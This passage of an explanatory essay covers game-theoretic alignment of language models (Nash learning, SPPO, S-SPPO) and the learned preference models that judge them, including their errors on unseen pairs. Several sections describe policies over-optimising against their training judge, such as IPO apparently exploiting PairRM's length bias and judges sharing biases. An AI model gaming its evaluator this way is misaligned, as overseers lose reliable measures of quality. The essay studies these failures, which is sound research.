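# The learned preference model as judge in game-theoretic alignment of language models

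## The preference game and the judge that scores it

Developers first train a large language model on trillions of fragments of text until it predicts the next fragment well. At that point the model often follows instructions poorly, so they train it further on human feedback, a stage called alignment. Experts can provide this feedback by writing example answers, but it is usually cheaper to collect comparisons, where a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one.

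Most developers who train language models on comparisons between responses use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns the comparisons into a score for each response and trains the model to produce high-scoring responses. A smaller family of methods skips the score and treats alignment as a game in which two language models answer the same prompt and the preferred answer wins. These methods look for a model that no rival beats more than half the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gave this approach its name. People cannot compare every pair of responses produced in training, so a judge stands in for them. The judge is either a preference model (a network that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that the first is preferred) or a language model prompted to choose between them.

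### One score per response

A scalar reward model is a network that reads a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). RLHF connects these numbers with comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 under which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

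The sign ≻ means "beats". Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of alignment, traces the formula above to a simple model of choice in which a person perceives each response's score plus random noise and picks the response with the larger total. The formula follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution. Chess ratings are based on much the same idea.

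Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, adjusting the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. They then train the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training maximizes the average score of the policy's responses minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to avoid training a separate reward model, but in its standard form it still assumes the Bradley-Terry model.

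A model that gives each response a single score r cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because r(A) would have to exceed itself. Bradley-Terry also requires the log-odds around any loop of three comparisons to sum to zero, so two comparisons determine the third. If A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C two-thirds of the time, Bradley-Terry gives A an 80% chance of beating C.

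Psychologists have long argued about whether individuals hold cyclic preferences, but a group can produce a cycle even when every member is consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people. The first ranks the responses y3, y1, y2, the second ranks them y2, y3, y1, and the third ranks them y1, y2, y3. Two of the three prefer y1 to y2, two prefer y2 to y3, and two prefer y3 to y1. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives every response the same score, so it predicts an even split on each pair when the real split is two to one.

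Even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly, a policy with a higher average score can lose more often than it wins against one with a lower average score. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that score 0, log 9 and log 2. One policy returns the second response a third of the time and the first response otherwise. Its average score is 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a policy that always returns the third response, but its probability of winning against that policy is only 49/99. The problem goes away if the first policy is free to return the second response every time, but constraints such as a penalty for departing from the reference policy can prevent it from doing so.

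### The game and its solution

Munos and colleagues model pairwise comparisons directly. They write P(y ≻ y' | x) for the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y' given the prompt x. They require only antisymmetry, which means that P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 − P(y' ≻ y | x), so the probability for a response compared with itself is one half. Because there is no other constraint, preferences may form cycles.

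The notation extends to policies. P(π ≻ π') is the win rate of policy π against policy π', that is, the average of P(y ≻ y' | x) when x comes from a pool of prompts, y from π and y' from π'. The objective is

π* = arg max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

For each policy π, the inner step finds the opponent against which π does worst. The outer step picks the policy whose worst case is best.

The solution π* is a Nash policy, meaning that no other policy beats it more than half the time. An opponent can always copy a policy π, and antisymmetry makes that contest a tie, so no policy has a worst-case win rate above one half. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of the game does not depend on which player commits first. Since the two players face identical situations, that value must be one half, and π* wins at least half the time against every policy. When both players use π*, neither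 gains by switching, which is what a Nash equilibrium requires. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and restricts the rivals to a stated class of policies. The guarantee is relative, so the Nash policy is still poor if every response within reach is poor.

Researchers measure a policy's distance from this solution by the duality gap. When the same policy plays both sides of the game, the gap is twice the amount by which its strongest opponent's win rate against it exceeds one half. The gap is zero at the equilibrium.

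Voting theorists reached the same solution decades earlier. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), credit Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984) with the idea of choosing by lottery when majority preferences form a cycle. The lottery comes from a game in which the payoff for each pair of alternatives is the share of voters who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. The game's equilibrium strategies are called "maximal lotteries". An alternative that beats every other head to head is chosen with certainty.

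### A population of three types

Munos and colleagues illustrate the equilibrium with a population in which each type of person has a firm view on one pair of responses and is indifferent about the other two pairs. Type 1 makes up a share 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other types 1/3 + ε/2 each. At ε = 0.1 the population looks like this:

| Type | Share of people | Firm view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | y2 over y1 |
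| 2 | 38.3% | y1 over y3 |
| 3 | 38.3% | y3 over y2 |

The population's preference on a pair is the share of the type with a firm view on that pair plus half the share of everyone else. For y2 over y1, this is 0.233 + 0.767/2 = 0.617. The same calculation gives 0.692 for both y1 over y3 and y3 over y2, so the preferences form a cycle.

In any three-way cycle, the equilibrium gives each response weight in proportion to the margin between the other two, where the margin is the winner's probability minus one half. With these weights, every response does equally well against the mixture, so a rival cannot gain by favoring one. For example, a rival that always returns y1 gains 0.192 against y3 and loses 0.117 against y2, and these cancel only if the weights on y2 and y3 are in the ratio 0.192 to 0.117. The margin between y2 and y3 is also 0.192, so the same argument for the other responses gives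 weights proportional to 0.192 for y1 and y2 and 0.117 for y3. Dividing each margin by their sum, about 0.5, gives equilibrium weights of 0.383, 0.383 and 0.233.

A Bradley-Terry reward model of the same population scores y1 slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximises the score always returns y1. A rival that always returns y2 would beat that policy 61.7% of the time. The top score also switches from y1 to y2 when ε goes from slightly positive to slightly negative, while the equilibrium weights barely change.

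Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is better aligned with the diversity of human preferences. This seems right in that the policy still uses all three responses, but it does not use them in proportion to how many people favour each one. The smallest type favours y2, which appears 38% of the time, while the type that favours y3 makes up 38% of the people, yet y3 appears only 23% of the time. The policy also does not tailor its answers to the person asking, since it samples from the same distribution for every user.

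### One step of self-play

Nobody can solve the game for a real language model by listing its possible responses, because there are far too many. Developers instead approach the equilibrium in small steps, mostly through self-play, in which the policy competes against itself or against an earlier or mixed version of itself. In the scheme of Munos and colleagues, a step goes as follows:

- The training program draws a prompt x, then samples a response y from the current policy and a response y' from the opponent.
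- The judge returns the probability that y beats y'.
- The program subtracts one half, the score of any policy against itself, and then subtracts the penalty τ log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)). Here μ is the reference policy and τ sets the strength of the penalty.
- If the result is positive, the program changes the network's weights so that y becomes more probable. If it is negative, y becomes less probable.

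Suppose the judge returns 0.8, τ is 0.1, and the policy already produces y twice as often as the reference policy. The signal is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.07 = 0.23, so y becomes more probable. Once y is about twenty times as probable as under the reference policy, the penalty reaches 0.3 and the signal falls to zero, even though the judge still returns 0.8.

Other methods vary this procedure. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) takes as its baseline a self-play rule that multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its average win rate against the current policy. Tsai and colleagues study a method that samples several responses per prompt, has an annotator model rate them, and trains on pairs whose ratings differ widely. They note that this practical loop approximates the theory but lacks its guarantees.

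Cyclic preferences can keep the policy from settling. If the policy in the three-type example mostly returns y1, then y2 wins most contests and becomes more common, after which y3 starts to win, and then y1 again. Munos and colleagues point out that under ordinary methods the policy may circle the equilibrium while only the average of all past policies converges, and storing many past language models takes a lot of memory. The penalty helps the current policy itself converge. They prove that it does so under their algorithm, Nash-MD, in the idealised case where the policy is a table with a separate entry for every response. After T steps, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)).

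That equilibrium is for the penalised game, though, and generally differs from the original game's. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, describe the resulting bias as unavoidable for methods that rely on a penalty. *A Meta-Algorithm for Aligning LLMs with General Preferences* similarly argues that earlier algorithms either diverge or settle on the Nash policy of a modified game, and so lose the guarantee of winning half the time. Both papers offer algorithms that converge to the original game's equilibrium, though Chen and colleagues' result requires that some equilibrium give every response a positive probability.

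Still, one reason to keep the penalty is that the judge may be more accurate on responses that resemble the reference policy's, which is partly why Munos and colleagues introduce it. Without the penalty, training can solve the judge's game more exactly, but the policy can also move to responses on which the judge is least reliable. According to Tang and colleagues, most existing self-play methods have no explicit penalty of this kind.

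### What people prefer and what the judge returns

The definition of P refers to people's true preferences, P*, which give the probability that a randomly chosen person from the target population prefers one response to another. The training program never has access to P*. Instead, it queries the judge, which returns judged preferences, P̂. In the two-stage protocol that Zeng and colleagues set out, for example, developers first fit a preference model to a set of raters' comparisons, then search for the equilibrium of the fitted model without further input from the raters.

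Munos and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, P̂ would equal P* on every pair the data might contain. They acknowledge that finite data and approximate models weaken this result. Tang and colleagues describe the judge as "typically a surrogate" that may be wrong about responses unlike those it was trained on, either because of estimation error or because the network is too small.

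The data also cover only a small share of the response pairs that can arise in the game. UltraFeedback, the dataset Tsai and colleagues use, has four GPT-4-rated responses for each of about 64,000 prompts, or six possible pairs per prompt. A policy in self-play keeps generating new responses that belong to none of those pairs.

Errors in P̂ can have effects that are hard to anticipate. In the example with three types, if the judge is right about both pairs that include y3 but returns 0.517 instead of 0.617 for y2 over y1, the margin between y1 and y2 shrinks from 0.117 to 0.017. The equilibrium of the judged game then gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.479, 0.479 and 0.042, so y3 nearly disappears because of a mistake about the other two responses. No rival beats this policy according to the judge, but according to the population, a rival that always returns y2 beats it 54.8% of the time,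 a duality gap of about 0.10. If the judge were off by twelve points instead of ten, it would put y1 ahead of y2, the cycle would vanish from the judged game, and the policy would always return y1, as the reward-maximising policy does.

The equilibrium theorems therefore describe P̂. What they imply for people depends on the probabilities the judge returns for pairs that no rater compared, and on what a policy learns by training against those probabilities. The example also raises a question about the game's purpose, which its proponents describe as acting on conflicting preferences without first forcing them into a single ranking. If the judge removes the conflict before the game begins, whoever built the judge has already decided how to resolve it, perhaps without noticing.

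## Which judges published systems use

Munos and colleagues trained their own judge on human comparisons. Later teams used a small preference model that others had released, and one team prompted GPT-4 to act as the judge. In all of these systems, human preferences influence the policy only through a model, and another language model usually evaluates the trained policy.

### Where the judges come from

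Munos and colleagues tested their algorithm, Nash-MD, on summaries of Reddit posts. Their judge started as T5X-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters. A prompt told it that it was an expert summary rater, showed it a text and two summaries, and asked it to output 1 or 2. The researchers took the model's raw output value for one token, rather than a written answer, and passed it through the function σ to get the probability that the first summary is better. They then fitted the model to 92,820 human comparisons. The theory of the game assumes that this probability and the one the judge gives when the summaries swap places sum to 1, but nothing in the design guarantees it.

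At its peak, the judge agreed with the raters on about 78% of a test set of high-confidence comparisons, compared with a peak of about 76% for a scalar reward model of the same size trained on the same data. Munos and colleagues also tried judges with 110 million and 11 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size but improved little between 3 billion and 11 billion, so they kept the 3-billion-parameter model. The 78% figure was measured on summaries that people had already compared, and the judge's accuracy on the new summaries produced during training could be higher or lower.

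In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead used an existing judge, PairRM, for their method, SPPO. PairRM is a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on human preference datasets. The policies, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, are roughly 18 and 20 times as large. PairRM returns a relative score for each pair of responses, and σ converts the score into a probability. The scores around a loop of three responses need not sum to zero, so PairRM can represent a preference cycle.

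Wu and colleagues justify choosing PairRM by its results on public benchmarks, where they report that it beats most reward models based on language models and roughly matches one with 13 billion parameters. They also cite as precedent an earlier model, Snorkel, which used PairRM with DPO. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, kept PairRM because SPPO had used it, and also kept SPPO's base models and source of prompts. The same small network from 2023 has judged the responses in three successive systems, and in the versions of DPO and other methods that Wu and colleagues trained for comparison. Any systematic fault in PairRM would have affected the training of all these policies.

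A judge can also rate responses one at a time. According to Wu and colleagues, Direct Nash Optimization (Rosset and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to score each response and built its training pairs from the scores. It also added responses written by GPT-4 to the training data as examples of good answers, and its practical version trained with the ordinary DPO objective instead of the one derived from the game. Because each response had a single score, any cycles in people's preferences were lost before training began, even though the method's theory allows for them. The loop that Tsai and colleagues study seems to share this feature.

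The table sets out the three systems that use a pairwise judge.

| System | Judge in training | Source of the judge's preferences | Contests the judge decides | Evaluator of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, by Munos and colleagues | T5X-XL, 3 billion parameters | 92,820 human comparisons of summaries | One pair per sampled prompt at each of 10,000 steps | PaLM 2 Large |
| SPPO, by Wu and colleagues | PairRM, 0.4 billion parameters | Existing human-preference datasets | Every pair among five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, plus tests with fixed answers |
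| S-SPPO, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues | PairRM, with a correction for similar responses | As for SPPO | As for SPPO | GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, plus a mathematics test |

### How often training asks the judge

In Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, which here is the model after supervised training on example summaries. With a mixing weight of 0, the policy plays against itself, and with a weight of 1, it plays against the fixed reference policy. The program blends the two policies' probabilities one token at a time, because blending the probabilities of whole summaries would require too much computation. As a result, the opponent differs slightly from the one in the convergence proof.

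The judge evaluates each pair once, and training runs for 10,000 steps. Even with only ten prompts per step, it would make 100,000 comparisons, more than the number of human comparisons it was trained on.

SPPO uses the judge more heavily. For each prompt, the policy writes five responses, and PairRM compares every pair. A response's estimated win rate is its average probability of beating each of the five, with the comparison against itself counted as one half. If PairRM gives a response probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 against the other four, its estimated win rate is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7. SPPO keeps only the responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores, then trains the policy to raise or lower the probability of each according to how far its win rate is above or below one half.

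Five responses make ten pairs, so 60,000 prompts produce about 600,000 comparisons over SPPO's three rounds of training. Wu and colleagues also tested how much the exact win rates matter. They still had PairRM pick the best and worst of five responses, but estimated the win rates from those two alone. After three rounds, the policy scored 28.3% on their main benchmark, compared with 28.5% using win rates from all five, with both scores adjusted for response length. The unadjusted scores differed more, at 28.2% and 31.0%. This suggests that much of PairRM's influence comes from choosing which two responses to train on, though this is only one experiment.

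People cannot easily replace the judge because they would take far longer to compare the responses. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that one round of SPPO with Llama-3-8B takes about 66 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors, including about 49 minutes to generate and judge the responses. A round covers about 20,000 prompts and so about 200,000 pairs of responses. A person who spent one minute on each pair would need more than 3,300 hours.

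PairRM also stays the same from round to round while the policy changes. According to Munos and colleagues, an advantage of preference models is that developers can keep one between rounds and add comparisons of the new policy's responses. SPPO and S-SPPO keep the model but collect no new human comparisons, so PairRM is not trained on the new policy's responses.

### Asking people directly

Munos and colleagues also describe a version of their method that needs no trained judge. The program samples two responses, and a randomly chosen person picks the better one. The program then replaces the judge's probability with 1 if the person picked the policy's response and 0 otherwise. On average, this gives the correct update for the true preferences P*, without the errors a preference model could introduce.

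A human judge is hard to use during training because they have to answer as soon as the responses exist. Otherwise, training has to wait or continue with a policy that has changed since writing them. Single votes are also noisy. If 60% of people prefer the policy's response, a perfect judge would return 0.6 every time, which gives a signal of +0.1 after the program subtracts one half. A single person's vote gives either +0.5 or −0.5, and it takes about a hundred votes on the same pair before their average is reliably positive. Training can average out this noise over different pairs, but it then needs many more of them.

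Theoretical work also suggests that noisy answers require more comparisons. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) analyse self-play in which each pair receives one yes-or-no answer, drawn at random according to the preference probability. The answer could come from a person or a model. Their convergence proof for plain self-play uses a number of pairs per step that grows in proportion to the step number. If the first step used one pair, the thousandth would use 1,000, and the total by then would be about 500,000. They attribute this requirement partly to the fact that the best reply to the policy changes whenever the policy does. Their practical method, Nash Prox, makes training steadier by also penalising the policy for moving away from a running average of its own recent versions.

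Direct questioning therefore seems rarely practical for training a language model at this scale. It could still work for a small number of steps, or as an occasional check on a trained judge.

### What else the judge decides

In SPPO, PairRM labels the training pairs, and Wu and colleagues also used it to choose the training settings, picking those with the highest average PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. They applied the same rule to the competing methods they retrained, which makes the comparison fairer but means that all these methods were tuned to the same judge. In S-SPPO, PairRM both labels the pairs and selects the checkpoint (the saved copy of the policy) that goes forward to the next round.

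Using one judge for all of these tasks removes a check on its errors. If PairRM wrongly favours some feature of a response, training makes that feature more common, and selection then favours the checkpoint where it is most common. A separate judge or a small panel of raters could catch the error during selection, which requires far fewer judgments than training.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues found one apparent fault in PairRM. A judge should presumably return a probability near one half when two responses mean almost the same thing. To measure similarity in meaning, they used a separate text encoder, a network that turns each response into a list of numbers for comparison. PairRM often returned probabilities far from one half even when the similarity score was above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other encoders gave similar results.

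This evidence has limits. The pairs are the best and worst of five responses as ranked by PairRM, so large margins are expected. Responses with similar wording can also differ meaningfully in quality. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that one minus sign can make a mathematical answer wrong, and that general-purpose encoders often miss such details.

Their remedy shrinks the judge's verdict towards one half as similarity rises:

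corrected win rate = 1/2 + (1 − S)(win rate − 1/2)

Here S is the similarity between the two selected responses. If PairRM gives the better response a win rate of 0.8 and S is 0.95, the corrected win rate is 0.515, so the pair has almost no effect on training. In a test with Llama-3-8B, this correction alone raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate from 44.8% to 46.2%, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Also pushing the policy's internal representations of the two responses apart raised it to 47.5%.

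PairRM still determines which response wins, but how much the win counts now depends on the encoder. Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that the corrected preferences still define a valid game, and they argue that self-play approaches its equilibrium. That equilibrium generally differs from the one PairRM's own probabilities would give, because the correction shrinks some margins more than others. The corrected preferences also reflect the developers' view of which differences matter.

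### Who judges the finished policy

Munos and colleagues write that the ideal evaluation would ask people to compare the summaries. As a proxy for human raters, they used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model than their training judge, and gave it the same instructions they had used to set up that judge. They estimated each win rate from 2,000 samples, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. They also scored the same policies with the training judge, with 1,000 comparisons each and a margin of error of at most 3.2 points.

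The table shows how often several policies beat an RLHF baseline that Munos and colleagues trained against the scalar reward model. Comparing the two sets of results gives some idea of how much a policy's success depends on the judge.

| Policy | Win rate over RLHF, training judge | Win rate over RLHF, PaLM 2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, mixing weight 0.125 | 76.9% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, mixing weight 0.25 | 75.2% | 51.9% |
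| Nash-MD, mixing weight 0.375 | 74.4% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD, mixing weight 0.5 | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| Self-play (mixing weight 0) | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Fixed opponent (mixing weight 1) | 16.7% | 14.8% |

Self-play beats RLHF about three times in four under the training judge, but about half the time under PaLM 2. Nash-MD with a mixing weight of 0.125 comes out ahead of every other policy under both judges, but its win rate against RLHF falls from 77% under the training judge to 60% under PaLM 2.

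The training judge's figures include the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but this can explain only a small part of the difference. The RLHF policy's penalised win rate over the reference policy is 97.5%. No win rate can exceed 100%, so the RLHF policy's penalty is at most 2.5 points, sampling error aside. Without the penalties, self-play's win rate over RLHF would therefore be at least 71.6%, still far above the 48.9% measured with PaLM 2, which was not used to train either policy. Most likely, the game-trained policies learned to score well with this particular judge, an advantage the RLHF policy lacked because it was trained with a different model.

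Munos and colleagues do not claim that their approach is superior to RLHF. They say a fair comparison is difficult because the two approaches rely on different models, whose quality also affects the outcome. They also had not tuned the methods carefully, and they present the experiment as a demonstration that the approach can work in practice. This caution seems right because, although the method beats their baseline with a mixing weight of 0.125 and PaLM 2 as judge, the result comes from one summarisation task and one judge.

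They also suggest that the policy trained against a fixed opponent may have engaged in "preference hacking", adapting too closely to the judge's verdicts on that one opponent, but their figures give this little support. A policy that had exploited the training judge should score well with that judge, but this one beat the reference policy 93.3% of the time by the judge's penalised measure, compared with about 98% for the other policies in the table. It was trained to beat the reference policy by this very measure, so incomplete training seems a more natural explanation.

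Wu and colleagues call human evaluation the benchmark for quality, but they use GPT-4 because human evaluation is hard to scale and reproduce. Their main test, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 prompts. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's answer with a reference answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. SPPO raised Mistral-7B's win rate on this test from 14.7% to 31.0%. The length-adjusted win rate, which allows for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers, rose from 17.1% to 28.5%.

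Using a second judge changed how SPPO compared with IPO, another method that avoids the Bradley-Terry model. PairRM ranks IPO's third-round policy above SPPO's, but GPT-4 Turbo gives IPO's a win rate of only 22.5%, against 31.0% for SPPO's. Wu and colleagues believe, plausibly, that IPO had exploited a bias in PairRM towards long responses, since its answers averaged 2,760 characters and SPPO's 2,163. They also argue that SPPO had not over-optimised against PairRM, because using PairRM to pick the best of 16 responses still improved its results.

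Changing the judge can affect a win rate as much as changing the training method. Chen, Zhu and colleagues scored the same answers from their final Llama-3-8B policy with two versions of the AlpacaEval judge, the GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo annotators. The length-adjusted win rate was 41.0% with GPT-4 and 47.5% with GPT-4 Turbo, a difference of 6.5 points. S-SPPO's advantage over SPPO was only 2.2 points with GPT-4 and 2.7 with GPT-4 Turbo. Both annotators scored the final S-SPPO policy higher than the final SPPO policy, but after the first round of training, SPPO scored slightly higher with GPT-4 and S-SPPO scored higher with GPT-4 Turbo.

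Tests with fixed answers do not require a judge. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge and reasoning, SPPO raised Mistral-7B's average from 65.7 to 66.4 and Llama-3-8B's from 68.4 to 70.3. On the mathematics test GSM8K, Llama-3-8B scored 78.9% after training with S-SPPO and 78.2% after training with SPPO. These results suggest that training did not damage the policies' general abilities, but they are weak evidence of which answers people would prefer.

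The main results for Nash-MD, SPPO and S-SPPO thus measure how often a language model favours the policy's answers. They show that models are the judges in practice, both during training and afterwards, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the training judge's preferences are wrong. When PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo disagree about two policies, at least one of them must differ from the people whose preferences they stand in for, but the disagreement does not show which.

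Agreement between judges is also hard to interpret, because two judges can share a bias. Wu and colleagues describe both PairRM and the GPT-4 judges as prone to favour longer answers, and Mistral-7B's average answer grew from 1,676 characters to 2,163 after SPPO and 2,326 after S-SPPO. Researchers created the length-adjusted win rate because they had noticed this bias. An unnoticed shared bias would raise a policy's score with both judges, and only a comparison with human ratings could reveal it.

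## What theorems say about errors on pairs no rater saw

Even when raters haven't compared every pair of responses, theorems can bound how badly a trained policy could do, given a certain amount of error in the judge or data that cover certain responses. The results are mostly discouraging for developers who fit a judge once and never update it. But they describe worst cases, and ordinary judges may do much better.

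### When the source of the training pairs stops mattering

Munos and colleagues give the most favourable result. They argue that a reward model depends on the policy that generated its training responses, while a preference model essentially does not. With unlimited data and a fully flexible network, the learned preference model P̂ would equal the true preference P*, which does not depend on that policy. A reward model has to fit all of a response's comparisons with one score, so the score depends on which other responses it was compared with.

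When preferences are cyclic, Bradley-Terry scores depend on which pairs are in the training data. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Suppose also that the policy supplying the training pairs writes B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each. The best-fitting scores then put A first and predict that A beats C 72% of the time, but the true figure is 33%. If the policy had mostly written C, the scores would have put B first, and if it had mostly written A, they would have put C first. With enough data, a preference model would predict the correct two-thirds in all three cases. It loses this advantage if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because one set of scores then fits any mixture of pairs.

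The result applies only to pairs in the support of the data, meaning that the policies that generated the data had some chance of producing both responses. For any other pair, every possible preference fits the data equally well. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so this condition is easy to meet in theory, but it guarantees little with a finite dataset. The 92,820 comparisons used to train the Nash-MD judge contain at most 185,640 different summaries. A style that makes up one in a million of the data policy's summaries would appear about 0.19 times on average, and two summaries in that style would almost never be compared with each other.

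Munos and colleagues accept that a real preference model may still depend on how developers collected its data, since its accuracy on any pair depends on how much similar data it was trained on. They expect this dependence to be much weaker than for a reward model, but they do not prove it. Their expectation seems reasonable for pairs that resemble the training data. It is less reassuring for the game, where training may lead the policy to produce responses that no rater saw, and where two preference models that fit the same comparisons equally well can predict different preferences.

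### How self-play finds the judge's mistakes

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reach a less favourable conclusion in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. They argue that fitting P̂ to a fixed dataset and then solving the game under P̂ typically leads to severe over-optimisation, so that P̂ favours the resulting policy but P* may not. A finite dataset is unlikely to give accurate estimates for every pair, and strong optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that P̂ overrates.

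The game is symmetric because the same judge scores both players, but this does not protect against errors on pairs no rater saw. For example, suppose people prefer any other response to a poor response z 80% of the time. The judge was trained on no comparisons involving z and wrongly gives z a 90% chance of beating any other response. It is right about all other pairs, which are ties.

At first, the policy returns z one time in a thousand. The judge scores z as beating the policy's typical response almost 90% of the time, and the other responses as winning slightly less than half of their contests. Training therefore makes z more common until both players always return it, which is the equilibrium of the judged game.

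The policy's win rate against itself is 50% throughout, whatever the judge's errors. The judge's bias cancels out only once both players have adopted it. Training looks successful because the trained policy beats the original about 90% of the time under the judge's preferences, but it would win only about 20% of the time under people's. The duality gap is zero under the judge's preferences and 0.6 under people's.

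### Keeping the policy near the reference

The usual protection against these errors is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Ye and colleagues justify it much as Munos and colleagues do, by the judge's lower accuracy on unfamiliar responses, and say the penalty's strength reflects how much developers trust the judge.

The example with z shows how the penalty works. In the penalised game, the equilibrium probability of each response is proportional to its reference probability times e^(w/τ), where w is its judged win rate against the equilibrium policy and τ is the strength of the penalty. The judged win rate of z is always 0.4 higher than that of the other responses, so the odds of returning z rise by a factor of e^(0.4/τ). If the reference policy returns z once in a thousand times, then:

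| Penalty strength τ | Probability of z at equilibrium | People's win rate for an ordinary response against the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 52% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 72% |
| No penalty | 100% | 80% |

Halving the penalty turns a small problem into a serious one. The penalty also has the same effect whether the judge's preference for a response is mistaken or correct. Even if z were as good as the judge's figures imply, a penalty of 0.1 would hold it to 5%. Developers who choose a strong penalty therefore give up some good responses along with some bad ones, and they cannot tell from P̂ alone which are which.

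### Assuming the worst about unseen pairs

Another approach, which Ye and colleagues call pessimism, is to make the method cautious where the data are thin. Their algorithm fits P̂ as before, then keeps every candidate preference function whose predictions on the training pairs are close to P̂'s. It scores each policy using the rival and candidate function that together make that policy look worst, then picks the policy with the highest score.

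They prove a guarantee for this algorithm, on the assumption that P* is one of a finite number M of candidate functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's worst-case penalised win rate falls short of the equilibrium's by at most

4 √(2 ln(M/δ) · D / n)

n is the number of comparisons in the dataset and D is a coverage coefficient. D is large if some candidate function can match P̂ on the training pairs but differ from it on how the equilibrium policy does against some rival. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.05 takes about 215,000 comparisons if D is 1, and 21.5 million if D is 100.

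Ye and colleagues conclude that D "probably explodes" in realistic settings and that developers are unlikely to learn the best policy from a fixed dataset. They cite a report by Bai and colleagues that, during RLHF, the average ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and under the initial one exceeded e^25, or about 72 billion. Ye and colleagues also measured an average KL divergence of 456, over 15,000 prompts, between two of Google's Gemma models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 2 billion.

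This evidence is only suggestive, because both figures measure how different the policies' responses are, while D measures how differently the candidate functions behave on those responses. If preferences depend on a few features that the training data cover well, such as accuracy and tone, the candidates could agree even about texts that the initial policy would almost never write. D could then be modest even if the probability ratios are enormous. Nobody has shown that this is true of preference models, but because it is possible, a large ratio does not by itself imply a large error.

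Pessimism also has a weakness specific to games, which is that it can rely heavily on a response nobody has evaluated. Suppose people have compared A with B many times and prefer A 60% of the time, but have never compared z with either. A method that maximises a score can assume that z is worse than A and B, and return A. In the game, a cautious method must also allow for a rival that returns z and beats A every time. If the data permit any preference between z and the other two, and there is no penalty, the policy with the best worst case returns A half the time and z half the time. It guarantees only a 25% win rate.

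The penalty helps here because it also applies to a rival that leaves the reference policy. If the reference policy returns z once in a thousand times and τ is 0.1, a rival that always returns z incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln(1000) = 0.69, which is more than the 0.5 it could gain by winning every contest instead of tying. Pessimism thus seems most useful when combined with the penalty, and even then it needs data on how the equilibrium policy does against rivals whose penalty is smaller than their possible gain.

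### Asking people about new responses

Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the problem more directly. In Ye and colleagues' online method, one policy solves the game on the current P̂, while a second, the "enhancer", searches for responses whose comparison with the first policy's is most uncertain. People compare the two policies' responses, developers refit P̂, and the process repeats. In the z example, the enhancer would propose z because the data don't determine its win rate, and people would reject it.

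Ye and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies is close to the equilibrium under P*. With a million candidate functions, ten rounds, δ = 0.05 and a target shortfall of 0.05, the theorem requires about 1.4 million comparisons per round, or 14 million in total. Such constants are usually loose, so practical methods might need far fewer. The theorem also requires a search for the most uncertain policy, which nobody knows how to carry out exactly for a large network. Ye and colleagues instead sample several responses from the current policy and use the winner of a tournament among them. This finds responses that score well under the evaluator, which are not necessarily those on which P̂ is most uncertain.

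The search for uncertain responses matters because simply asking people about the policy's own responses may not be enough. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, study INPO, a standard self-play method that samples new responses in every round. They assume that each answer comes from the true preferences P*, so the judge makes no systematic errors. They still construct a game in which the method fails. If it uses batches of n for T rounds and

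4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4τ))

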